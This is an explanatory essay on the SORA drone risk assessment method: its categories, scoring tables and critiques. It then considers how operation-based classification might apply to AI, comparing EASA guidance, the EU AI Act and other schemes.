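# The SORA drone risk assessment as a model for classifying AI risk by operation

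## What SORA is and why drones are regulated by operation

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deciding how much evidence of safety a drone operator must supply before an aviation authority approves an operation. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation authorities, writes and revises it. The operator first describes the planned flights, and the seventh of the method's ten steps assigns them a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI, which sets how demanding the safety requirements will be. In the current edition, JARUS (2024) gives the example of an aircraft whose operator needs relatively little evidence of safety to fly it below 50 feet at a closed test range, but much more to fly it over a large city near an airport.

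The same drone can pose different risks depending on who is underneath it and what else is flying nearby. Operation-based classification therefore sets safety requirements by what a system does, where, and near whom, as well as by its design. SORA's calculation includes a drone's size and speed, so a large, fast aircraft generally faces stricter requirements than a small, slow one over the same town.

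### Why authorities did not copy the rules for crewed aircraft

Safety in crewed aviation depends on separate legal procedures, each with its own criteria, for aircraft designs, individual aircraft, pilots and operators. Huttunen (2019), in *Drone Operations in the Specific Category*, describes the European version. A company that wants to design aircraft needs approval as a design organisation. Its design then goes through type certification, which often takes several years. The company and the authority settle which standards apply, agree on a programme for showing compliance and complete it before the authority issues the certificate. Each aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness, and approved organisations must maintain it. Pilots must prove their knowledge and flying skill and hold a medical certificate. An airline needs an air operator certificate, for which it must show trained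 staff, manuals, a safety management system, insurance and adequate finances. Huttunen calls this system aircraft-centric because it relies so heavily on the airworthiness of the aircraft.

That burden makes much more sense for an aircraft with passengers in it that may fly over almost anything than for a small camera drone over a wheat field. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar argument in its *Concept of Operations for Drones* (2015). According to industry data, EASA countries had 2,495 operators, more than the rest of the world together, and 114 manufacturers of drones weighing up to 150 kilograms. The operators' work ranged from farming and pipeline inspection to sports photography, and many of the newer manufacturers were small or medium-sized firms from outside aviation. EASA concluded that regulators should treat drones "in a manner proportionate to the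 risk of the specific operation" rather than simply transpose the system for crewed aircraft. In *The roll out of the EU "operation centric" approach* (2016), EASA added that prescriptive rules about the aircraft were a poor foundation because nobody could yet foresee what drone technology would bring.

The 2015 concept also allowed trade-offs that are difficult to make under separate licences. EASA accepted that an operator might compensate for some weaknesses in the aircraft by limiting the flight or using better-qualified crew. Conversely, flying close to crowds could become acceptable if the drone had safety features such as a device to limit the energy of an impact and an automatic routine for a lost radio link. An authority can allow these trade-offs only if it assesses the aircraft, crew and location together.

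Until 2018 the EU left the regulation of most drones lighter than 150 kilograms to its member states. *The regulation of unmanned aircraft systems in the European Union* (Truxal and Scott, 2024) describes the result as a patchwork. A new basic regulation in 2018 brought civil drones of every weight under EU law, and detailed rules followed in 2019. EASA later said these rules formalised the concept it had proposed in 2015 on the basis of JARUS's work.

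### Open, specific and certified

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) puts every drone operation into one of three categories. In the open category, the operator needs no authorisation or declaration but must stay within fixed limits. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, and the pilot must normally keep it in sight and within 120 metres of the ground. It must stay a safe distance from people and may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything.

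The certified category, at the other end, works much like crewed aviation, with a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, where applicable, licensed pilots. It covers carrying people, carrying dangerous goods that could put others at high risk in an accident, and flying over crowds with drones that the rules require to hold a certificate. Huttunen describes these drones as measuring three metres or more and designed for such flights. An authority can move any other operation into this category if it concludes that only certification would control the risk.

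The specific category covers everything in between. An operator who breaks even one of the open limits falls into this category, and must normally carry out a risk assessment and submit it with an application. If the authority finds the risks adequately mitigated, it authorises one or more operations, specified by time, place or both. SORA is a method for carrying out the risk assessment. JARUS tells operators to check before they start the assessment that neither of the other categories applies, that the authority has not prohibited the operation, and that no standard scenario covers it. A standard scenario is a type of operation for which regulators have already worked out the safety measures, so the operator only has to declare that it will follow them.

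For SORA, an operation is mostly a set of physical circumstances, and its purpose hardly matters. An early JARUS draft of one such scenario, which Huttunen describes, covered flights beyond the pilot's sight, over sparsely populated land, in reserved airspace, by drones smaller than three metres. It did not specify whether the drone was photographing a building site or counting trees. The EU categories likewise do not distinguish between commercial and leisure flying.

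In the specific category, the risk assessment covers matters that crewed aviation divides among several institutions. For instance, there is no general pilot licence in this category. Instead, the assessment determines how strict the requirements are for crew training, fitness, maintenance and design quality. Huttunen welcomes this flexibility because photography over a city and inspection over farmland need different safeguards. But Huttunen also argues that putting so many questions into one procedure loses some of the structure and attention to detail that made civil aviation safe, and leaves national authorities with many individual judgements to make and keep consistent.

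### Who has to prove what to whom

The applicant, the party that wants to fly, performs the SORA and bears the burden of showing that the operation is safe. Once the authority approves the operation, the applicant becomes the operator and is responsible for keeping every flight within the approved limits.

The operator must prove that the operation is safe, but the drone's designer often holds the evidence. According to JARUS, the design and production organisation has unique evidence, such as test results, system architecture and software documentation, which it "may choose" to make available to operators or the authority. Designers have a commercial reason to share it, because a drone with ready evidence for a given SAIL is easier to sell to operators who need that level. JARUS expects some designers to use SORA as a source of design targets for this purpose.

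The competent authority, usually the national aviation authority, judges the case and grants the approval. It may ask for more than SORA requires. Where SORA requires independent verification, a competent third party reviews the evidence. The authority can appoint an outside body to do this or do it itself. FlightGlobal reports that in the UK, the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis assesses the flightworthiness of drones and makes recommendations to the Civil Aviation Authority, which then decides.

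In the EU, the designer's part becomes less voluntary as the SAIL rises, as EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out. Up to SAIL III, national authorities may collect the designer's evidence, most of it declarations, through the operator. At SAIL IV, the designer must obtain a design verification report from EASA. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate. Classification by operation therefore still leads to certifying the design at the highest levels, but the planned flight determines whether a certificate is required.

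### Versions and adoption

JARUS first released SORA to the public in June 2017. Version 2.0 followed in January 2019 and version 2.5 on 13 May 2024, when a plenary meeting in Kazakhstan agreed on it (Unmanned Airspace, *JARUS publishes SORA 2.5 for specific category UAS risk assessment*, 2024). Contributors to version 2.5 included regulators from Europe, the United States, China, Australia and elsewhere, as well as companies such as Wing, Zipline and DJI. The stated reason for using SORA changed slightly between editions. JARUS (2019) offered it for cases where traditional certification might not suit an applicant who wanted to fly "in a limited or restricted manner". In the 2024 edition, the test is whether certification would be appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

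JARUS cannot bind anyone, so each authority decides whether to adopt SORA and in what form. EASA adopted version 2.0 through Executive Director Decision 2019/021/R of 9 October 2019 as an "acceptable means of compliance", a non-binding standard that an operator can use to show that it meets the regulation. It adopted version 2.5 through *Executive Director Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which is dated 15 September 2025 and took effect the day after its publication. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) gives the publication date as 29 September. Citations of the new material can differ because EASA's *Corrigendum to Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) renumbered the main amendment from 3 to 4 in December 2025.

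Operators could apply under version 2.5 at once, but version 2.0 also stayed in force, and each member state could choose how long to keep accepting applications under it. EASA recommended six months, so Norway set its cut-off at 31 March 2026. EASA expected operators with existing authorisations to keep them for two years, but left the exact validity to each state. Some operators had reason to switch early, because version 2.0 is stricter in some cases, particularly on keeping a drone inside its approved area.

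EASA also removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements from the text because it considered them insufficiently proportionate, but it still recommended a vulnerability assessment for operations above SAIL III. Most commenters on the draft wanted it to stay close to the JARUS version, partly because they hoped that products and services approved in one country would be accepted in another.

The UK has its own adaptation of version 2.5, called UK SORA. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK SORA-based Operational Authorisations*, it replaced the Operating Safety Case method on 23 April 2025, and authorisations under UK SORA last twelve months. The older method was mainly qualitative, and the Authority presents SORA as more quantitative. At the launch, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2025) counted 67 other countries that use SORA.

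### What SORA counts as harm

SORA is quantitative partly because JARUS limits it to two harms: fatal injuries to third parties on the ground and fatal injuries to third parties in the air. In practice, this means a drone falling on someone or colliding with a crewed aircraft. Third parties are people outside the operation. The EU legal term is "uninvolved persons", which also covers anyone unaware of the operator's instructions and safety precautions. The calculation excludes participants because they should have accepted the risk by informed consent, but the operator must still protect them.

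SORA counts deaths because they are well defined and authorities almost always learn of them, so JARUS regards the risk of under-reporting as close to zero. Deaths are also easy to state as a rate per flight hour, which lets the method aim at a numerical target. JARUS chose that target so that drones would endanger outsiders no more than crewed aviation already does.

SORA leaves out many kinds of risk. JARUS excludes harm that builds up over time, such as harm from toxic emissions, along with privacy, environmental damage and financial loss. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) also excludes data protection, liability, insurance and security. SORA does not cover the carriage of people or the extra hazards of dangerous cargo, and it leaves collisions between two drones to a later edition.

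SORA covers fewer risks than the EASA concept behind it. In 2015 EASA listed damage to critical infrastructure among the safety risks that drone regulation must take into account. JARUS excluded it from SORA because the harm is harder to define than a death and countries differ in how sensitive they are to it. JARUS recommends assessing this risk separately, together with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure.

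An authority may weigh these harms separately, and the operator must still obey every other law that applies. A successful SORA supports only the claim that the operation is acceptably unlikely to kill a bystander or someone in another aircraft.

### The question for AI

AI regulators face a choice similar to the one EASA faced in 2015. They can use capability-based classification, which sets safety requirements by what an AI model can do, wherever someone uses it. Like type certification, this approach starts with the product. Or they can set requirements for each deployment, as SORA does for flights. This second approach has an obvious appeal for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, often in the hands of organisations other than the developer. Using a model to suggest recipes and using the same model to rank patients in an emergency department seem to differ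 in risk about as much as flying a drone over a test range and flying it over a city.

Comparing AI with drones requires care because a "use" of AI usually means its purpose, whereas SORA classifies flights mostly by place, height and the number of people below. Drone regulators also had a harm they could count and an operator they could hold responsible for each flight. Can authorities classify AI in the same way, using the description of a deployment to determine how much proof of safety its operator must provide?

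## How SORA derives an assurance level from an operation

In step 1 of SORA, the applicant documents the operation. Steps 2 and 3 score the danger to people on the ground, steps 4 to 6 deal with the danger to crewed aircraft, and step 7 combines the two into the SAIL. Step 8 sets requirements for containment, which means keeping the drone within its approved area and the buffer around it. Step 9 sets the other safety requirements, and in step 10 the applicant assembles the evidence for all of them. JARUS advises applicants to discuss the results of the first nine steps with the authority before they gather that evidence, while they can still adjust the planned flight.

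Suppose an operator wants to fly a drone over suburbs with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, in airspace where it would seldom meet a crewed aircraft. The drone is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second.

### Scoring the ground risk

The applicant first draws the operational volume, which is the space for normal flight plus a margin where the crew must use contingency procedures to bring the drone back. On the ground, a ground risk buffer surrounds this area. If the crew lose control of the drone entirely, it should come down no farther out than this buffer. JARUS calls this situation loss of control of the operation, and defines it as a state that contingency procedures could not handle or whose outcome depends largely on luck. A crash counts as loss of control even if it happens inside the operational volume.

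In step 2 the applicant looks up the intrinsic ground risk class (GRC), which is the score before any safety measures:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
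| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

The operator uses the first column that fits both the drone's size and its speed, and the row for the most densely populated part of the area. The example drone scores 6. The speed used is the highest the designer allows, even if the operator promises to fly more slowly. Drones of up to 250 grams and 25 metres per second score 1 everywhere.

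Step 3 lets the applicant subtract points for measures that make a death less likely once the drone is out of control. The number of points depends on the measure's robustness, which rates both how well it works and how well the applicant has shown that it works. Sheltering takes off 1 point at low robustness and 2 at medium, on the reasoning that a roof protects people from a drone that could not break through it. Restricting the flight, for example to hours when fewer people are about, takes off 1 or 2. Observing the ground during the flight takes off 1. A parachute or other means of softening the impact takes off 1 at medium robustness and 2 at high.

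If the example drone meets JARUS's Annex B criteria for low-robustness sheltering and a medium-robustness parachute, its final GRC is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. A parachute changes how the drone comes down, so the applicant must also check whether the buffer is still the right size.

### Adding the air risk

The air risk class (ARC) runs from a to d and reflects how often a drone would typically meet a crewed aircraft. Unless the authority has published a collision risk map, the applicant finds the class with a decision tree based on altitude, air traffic control, nearby airports and whether the land below is urban. ARC-a covers airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, such as a reserved zone or parts of Alaska. The example flight is in ARC-b, where the chance of an encounter is low but not negligible.

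In step 5 the applicant can argue for a lower class, for instance by limiting the hours of flight. Step 6 deals with the remaining traffic. In any class, a pilot who can see the drone may rely on looking out for other aircraft, with a documented plan for spotting and avoiding them. If the drone is beyond the pilot's sight, ARC-b requires a way to detect traffic, though it can meet lower standards than in ARC-c or ARC-d. Below 500 feet, JARUS expects the drone to avoid other aircraft mostly by descending rapidly.

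Step 7 reads the SAIL from the two results:

| Air risk | Final GRC 1 or 2 | GRC 3 | GRC 4 | GRC 5 | GRC 6 | GRC 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The example operation is assigned SAIL III. Every cell in the table is the higher of two levels, one from the ground risk and one from the air risk. Denney, Pai and Johnson explain in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS* (2018) that in version 1.0 applicants worked out both levels and took the higher. Low ground risk therefore never offsets high air risk. A flight over an empty field still needs at least SAIL IV in ARC-c, and SAIL VI in ARC-d.

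The same drone can be assigned any level from SAIL I to SAIL VI, depending on where and how it flies. Over a controlled ground area, from which the operator keeps all outsiders away, its intrinsic GRC is 1, which gives SAIL I in ARC-a. Over a city with just under 50,000 people per square kilometre, the GRC is 7 and the SAIL is VI if the operator uses no mitigations. With the sheltering and parachute from the suburban flight, the city flight would drop to SAIL IV in ARC-b. An operation with a final GRC above 7 falls outside SORA and usually moves to the certified category.

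### The numbers behind the levels

JARUS designed the levels to meet a target level of safety of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control separates the aircraft.

A point of GRC represents roughly a factor of ten in risk. The population bands rise by factors of ten, and JARUS generally allows a one-point reduction if a measure cuts the number of people at risk by about 90%. Each step in SAIL also represents a factor of ten. According to *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a technical document on drones that fly away, the method assumes 10^−SAIL losses of control of the operation per flight hour. That means one loss in 10 hours at SAIL I, one in 100 at SAIL II, and so on to one in a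 million at SAIL VI.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the logic of the ground-risk levels. At SAIL III, the crew may lose control once in 1,000 hours. To keep deaths below one per million hours, each loss of control must then cause fewer than 0.001 deaths on average, so a final GRC of 4 has to stand for about that much danger. At a GRC of 5 each loss is ten times as deadly, and control must fail ten times less often, which is SAIL IV. In general, with SAIL = GRC − 1:

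10^−SAIL losses per hour × 10^(GRC − 7) deaths per loss = 10^−6 deaths per hour

At a GRC of 7, a loss of control kills one person on average, and the crew is allowed to lose control at most once in a million hours.

JARUS also writes that the SAIL "is not quantitative". This is consistent with the rates because JARUS used them to arrange the levels but does not require applicants to demonstrate them. An applicant at SAIL III shows that the crew, procedures and aircraft meet a set of objectives, and JARUS assumes that an operation which meets them will have fewer than one loss of control per 1,000 hours. JARUS describes the objectives as "the collected experience of many experts", which is a weaker basis than measured failure rates. The UK Civil Aviation Authority likewise assumes that an application using the British version of the method meets the target. It is working with JARUS to update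 the accident data and validate the assumptions behind the target.

Measuring the loss-of-control rate directly would be practical only at the lower levels. By a standard statistical rule, an operator needs about 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. The same confidence in meeting the SAIL VI rate would take 3 million hours.

*Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) describes SORA as only qualitative but uses the SAIL to set a numerical limit for navigation errors that could endanger the aircraft. The limit is 10^−(SAIL+1) per flight hour or landing, or one in 10,000 at SAIL III. The study presents such values as possible guidance that may still change.

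### What counts as proof

Robustness has two components. Integrity is how much a measure reduces risk, and assurance is how certain it is that the measure achieves this. The overall rating is the lower of the two:

| | Low assurance | Medium assurance | High assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low integrity | Low | Low | Low |
| Medium integrity | Low | Medium | Medium |
| High integrity | Low | Medium | High |

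For low assurance, the applicant normally makes a declaration and must have the necessary evidence, but hands it over only if the authority asks. For medium assurance, the applicant supplies the evidence, typically test results or operational data. For high assurance, a competent third party must verify that the measure is good enough.

This can change the SAIL. Suppose the example drone has an excellent parachute, but the applicant only declares that it works. The parachute's robustness is then low, and a low-robustness parachute doesn't reduce the GRC. The final GRC is therefore 5 instead of 4, and the SAIL is IV instead of III, although the drone is the same.

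The SAIL in turn sets the robustness of 17 operational safety objectives (OSOs), which cover the operator, the crew, the design and the procedures. Four of them show how differently the requirements tighten:

| Objective | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define, validate and follow operational procedures | Low | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Train the remote crew and keep its skills current | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
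| Design and qualify the drone for adverse conditions | – | – | Medium | High | High | High |
| Design essential components to an airworthiness standard | – | – | – | Low | Medium | High |

A dash means that the applicant need not show compliance, although JARUS encourages them to consider the objective. Good procedures come first because even a small operator with an off-the-shelf drone can write and test them, while airworthiness standards, the core of traditional certification, come last. At SAIL I the applicant must meet 8 objectives, all at low robustness. The suburban flight at SAIL III must meet 16, with one at high robustness, nine at medium and six at low. At SAIL VI the applicant must meet all 17 at high robustness.

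### Keeping the drone inside its area

The ground risk score covers only the people under the operational volume and its buffer. Containment protects people farther away, in what JARUS calls the adjacent area. The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the example drone, the distance is 5.4 kilometres.

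JARUS works through this step with a drone of the same size and speed, also at SAIL III. The adjacent area averages 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre, with no large crowds nearby. Low-robustness containment is enough, provided the operator records two limits and plans every flight within them. The average density of the adjacent area may not exceed 50,000 people per square kilometre, and there may be no outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people within a kilometre of the operational volume. JARUS uses the average density here because it assumes a runaway drone flies off in a random direction.

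A lower SAIL can require stronger containment. If an outdoor event with 40,000 to 400,000 people took place within that kilometre, the same drone would need high-robustness containment at SAIL I or II, medium at SAIL III, and low from SAIL IV upwards. At SAIL II the crew may lose control once in 100 hours, which is tolerable only because few people are underneath, and is no longer tolerable if the drone can escape towards a stadium. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* describes a flyaway as a chain of events: the crew lose control, the drone does not crash inside the area or its buffer, the containment fails, and the drone flies beyond the buffer. When the first event is fairly likely, containment has to be more reliable to keep the whole chain improbable. At SAIL VI, the crew lose control so rarely that low-robustness containment is usually enough.

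Applicants could exploit this calculation by including land they don't intend to use in the operational volume, which would change the make-up of the adjacent area. JARUS warns authorities to look for this. According to ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper on the new containment rules, manufacturers and operators agree that the assumed probabilities of a flyaway are unrealistic and do not come from real data. They have a commercial interest in looser requirements, but if they are right about the missing data, nobody can yet tell how cautious the requirements are.

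### The case for a probabilistic basis

Denney, Pai and Johnson of NASA's Ames Research Center studied SORA version 1.0 and a draft of version 2.0. They found the method practical and attractive, but argued that it needed a mathematical foundation, especially for riskier operations such as flights beyond the pilot's sight over cities.

They objected to the subtraction in step 3. In the versions they examined, the GRC ranked flights by danger but didn't measure how much more dangerous one was than another, so taking 2 points from a score of 7 had no definite meaning. The subtraction would make sense only if the points for danger and mitigation measured the same thing. They also questioned why a flight beyond the pilot's sight scored higher for ground risk than an otherwise identical flight within it. The score was supposed to describe the danger once the drone was out of control, and SORA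 gave no reason why the pilot's view should affect that.

Their alternative starts from the bow tie diagram that version 1.0 relied on. The diagram has the loss of control in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left make the loss less likely, and barriers on the right make it less harmful. Denney and colleagues formally defined integrity, assurance and robustness, and built a simple probabilistic model of the diagram in which a barrier's integrity relates to its probability of failing. They illustrated the approach with a simplified version of a real safety case, which had passed regulatory scrutiny for flight tests of a drone traffic management system. They also proposed a Bayesian extension to represent how barriers depend on one another. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers gives the probability that both fail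 only if they fail independently, and radio interference, for example, might disable both at once.

Version 2.5, whose contributors include Johnson, largely answers the two objections about ground risk. Population density is now a number, and if each point represents a factor of ten, subtracting a point divides the risk by ten. Whether the pilot can see the drone no longer affects the intrinsic score, though observing the ground can still take a point off in step 3. EASA (2023) describes Annex F as the full justification for the GRC, one that most applicants never need to consult. The annex includes a model of the area in which a crashing drone would kill anyone present. EASA explains that the model assumes a fixed-wing aircraft because that type affects the largest area when it crashes, so the model may overstate the risk from other types of drone. However, in EASA's consultation on its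 guidance for calculating this area, one commenter argued that the guidance might not be conservative, since the result depends on what counts as a loss of control.

The change of model altered the SAIL assigned to some flights. *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (2025), by del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, who all contributed to version 2.5, applies both versions to the same hypothetical flights. A multicopter smaller than one metre, flying within sight over a dense city, rose from SAIL II under version 2.0 to SAIL IV under 2.5. A fixed-wing drone of up to eight metres, flying out of sight over a less dense urban area, fell from SAIL V to SAIL IV. Since the flights were identical, at least one version must have required the wrong amount of proof for them.

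Some of the criticism still applies. Subtracting one point for sheltering and another for a parachute implies that together they prevent 99% of deaths. But people under a solid roof are already safe, so the parachute has to achieve its share of the reduction among people outdoors. Dependencies like this were the reason for the Bayesian extension. For air risk, JARUS still calls the ARC a qualitative classification, and Annex G, which is to provide its theoretical basis, was unfinished when version 2.5 came out. The link between the 17 objectives and the permitted rates of loss of control still depends heavily on expert judgement.

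## Existing ways of classifying AI by where and how it is used

No published proposal appears to use SORA as a template for classifying AI in general. Several schemes share some of its features, and the closest concern machine learning in aircraft.

### Machine learning inside drones

Aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace a program's behaviour to written requirements and test it against them. A machine-learning component is hard to certify this way because it gets its behaviour from training data. Engineers also normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program, but *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why this check fails for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and prove very little.

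Researchers at the German Aerospace Center see SORA as a partial way around this. In the poster *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels, Torens and colleagues argue that operational limits can make up for a component that engineers cannot fully verify. For example, if a network that recognises landing sites has learned only from daytime images, the operator could restrict flights to daylight instead of proving that the network works at night. A separate runtime monitor would check the component's inputs and outputs against a formal specification during the flight, and trigger a safety measure if the drone broke a limit. Engineers would then have to certify the monitor, which is much easier than certifying the network. The Center has already used such a monitor in flight tests.

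This works well for limits that instruments can measure, such as the time of day, the drone's position or the phase of flight. It is harder to apply to a limit like "scenes similar to the training images", because someone must first define similarity precisely enough for a monitor to check. Schopferer and colleagues list formally defining such conditions as a remaining challenge. They also point out that aviation risk analysis relies heavily on failure rates, and that it is an open question how to estimate these for machine learning.

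### EASA's guidance on machine learning

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) covers aviation as a whole. It scales its requirements for applicants according to two ratings, the assurance level and the AI level. The assurance level reflects how critical the component is to safety. For aircraft, the table of requirements runs from A, the most critical, to D. The AI level reflects how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it can decide and act while a person oversees it and can override it, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human oversight. A system with several functions takes the highest AI level among them.

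The two ratings are largely independent, since a system that only displays information to a pilot can still be critical to safety. Together they determine which objectives the applicant must meet, such as testing the model in adverse conditions, and which of them must be satisfied with independence. The SAIL sets the robustness of SORA's 17 objectives in much the same way. However, the table has columns for the assurance levels used in aircraft and air traffic management but none for the SAIL, so a drone designer cannot look up the machine-learning objectives directly from a planned operation's SAIL.

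For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in aircraft components at levels A or B, because experience is limited and some methods for showing compliance do not exist yet. For models trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only level D.

Below that ceiling, if nobody can fully explain the model or verify its training, the designer can compensate by adding a monitor and a conventional backup system that takes over when the model's output looks wrong. The German proposal uses the same idea, but EASA allows it only for gaps in explainability and in the evidence about training. The applicant must still complete the safety assessment.

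For machine learning, EASA wants performance metrics from which the applicant can estimate the probability of each relevant type of failure. For ordinary software, aviation safety assessments usually rely on recognised development methods instead of quantifying reliability.

In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. The framework is generic, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026,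 would apply it to individual areas of aviation. Since EASA lists drone manufacturers among the affected parties, the second proposal would be the natural place to connect the AI requirements to the SAIL.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) opened a consultation on a new issue of the concept paper. The new issue adds guidance on more autonomous systems (Level 3) and on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error.

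EASA's most SORA-like principle concerns software tools that aviation organisations use. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the evidence should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but the same tool needs it if people rely on that output in a safety-related task without checking it.

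The US Federal Aviation Administration has started from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose this function because it is only advisory and has the low criticality rating D. The agency also considers drones and cargo flights suitable for gaining early experience with AI.

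### An operational design domain for each use

There is some interest outside aviation in borrowing assurance levels from other industries. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) cites the cybersecurity levels used for cars, where an analysis of threats and their likelihood helps determine how rigorous the protective measures must be. This resembles the step from risk score to SAIL, but it does not settle how to describe the use of a general-purpose model.

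*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes assessing an AI system within an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is designed to work. The paper came out in March 2023 and has been on the preprint server arXiv since June 2026. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable task, because there are too many applications and risks. Engineers already define ODDs for automated cars, because a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

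Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. Assessors look for hazards in the combinations of these categories. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data represents some skin tones poorly. In the healthcare domain, with race as the protected characteristic, the hazard is that the classifier misses cancers in patients with darker skin.

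Each hazard gets a risk index based on its probability and severity. The developers add mitigations, recalculate the index and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. They must do this for every intended use, even if the model is the same.

Khlaaf compares this with type certification, which never covers a "generic" vehicle. SORA can assign different levels even to a single design. Khlaaf's method also allows for this, but it produces a list of rated hazards rather than one level for the whole deployment. It also needs probabilities that are often unavailable. Khlaaf calls estimating the probability of AI failures an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

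### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The EU drone rules, by contrast, mostly ignore why someone is flying. The Act bans a few practices. Other systems can be high-risk because they are products that already need third-party assessment, or safety components of such products. They can also be high-risk because their purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes emergency patient triage, for example, but not recipe suggestions.

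A provider can avoid the high-risk classification for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A company that gives another provider's general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

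Critics object that legislators assigned the categories by area of use rather than by assessing risk. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that the Act lacks case-by-case classification, relies too little on empirical evidence and does not weigh risks against benefits. *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (Novelli et al., 2023) adds that such broad, static categories can misjudge the size of a risk. It proposes assessing specific scenarios with a model from climate research, in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the response. SORA has rough equivalents for much of this. For instance, it uses population density to measure exposure and treats sheltered people as less vulnerable.

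The criticism is fair, but a fixed list often lets companies tell in advance which rules apply. Drone regulation also begins with fixed categories, and SORA works only inside one of them. The AI Act, however, lacks a graded method inside its high-risk category. A modest recruitment tool and a system for triaging emergency patients face the same basic requirements, although under the Act, providers should take the intended purpose into account when meeting them.

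### A composite score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, also find the Act's categories too coarse, and propose a numerical score. They sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, into 29 types of vulnerability. For each type in a given deployment, the default formula is:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

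All the terms run from 0 to 1. U combines likelihood and impact on a curve. C stands for the social sensitivity of the context, G for the level of governance, T for technical exposure, E for the deployment environment and R for the risk that remains after safeguards. A further step varies the inputs at random, 10,000 times by default, to show how uncertain the score is.

The CORTEX score depends on the deployment. With the default values, false outputs score about 0.83 in a diagnostic assistant for healthcare and about 0.62 in an internal research model. But because the formula is a weighted sum, a low value for one term can offset a high value for another. SORA avoids this by taking the higher of the ground and air levels. Safeguards also have little effect on the CORTEX score. If they cut the healthcare assistant's remaining risk from 0.80 to 0.50, its overall score would fall by only 0.045.

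Two of the inputs are questionable measures of risk. Likelihood is based on how often a type of incident appears in the database, without counting how often people used the systems safely. G rises with the strictness of oversight, so a company with externally audited AI management can receive a higher risk score than one with weaker controls. In SORA, external verification can help an applicant earn a lower score.

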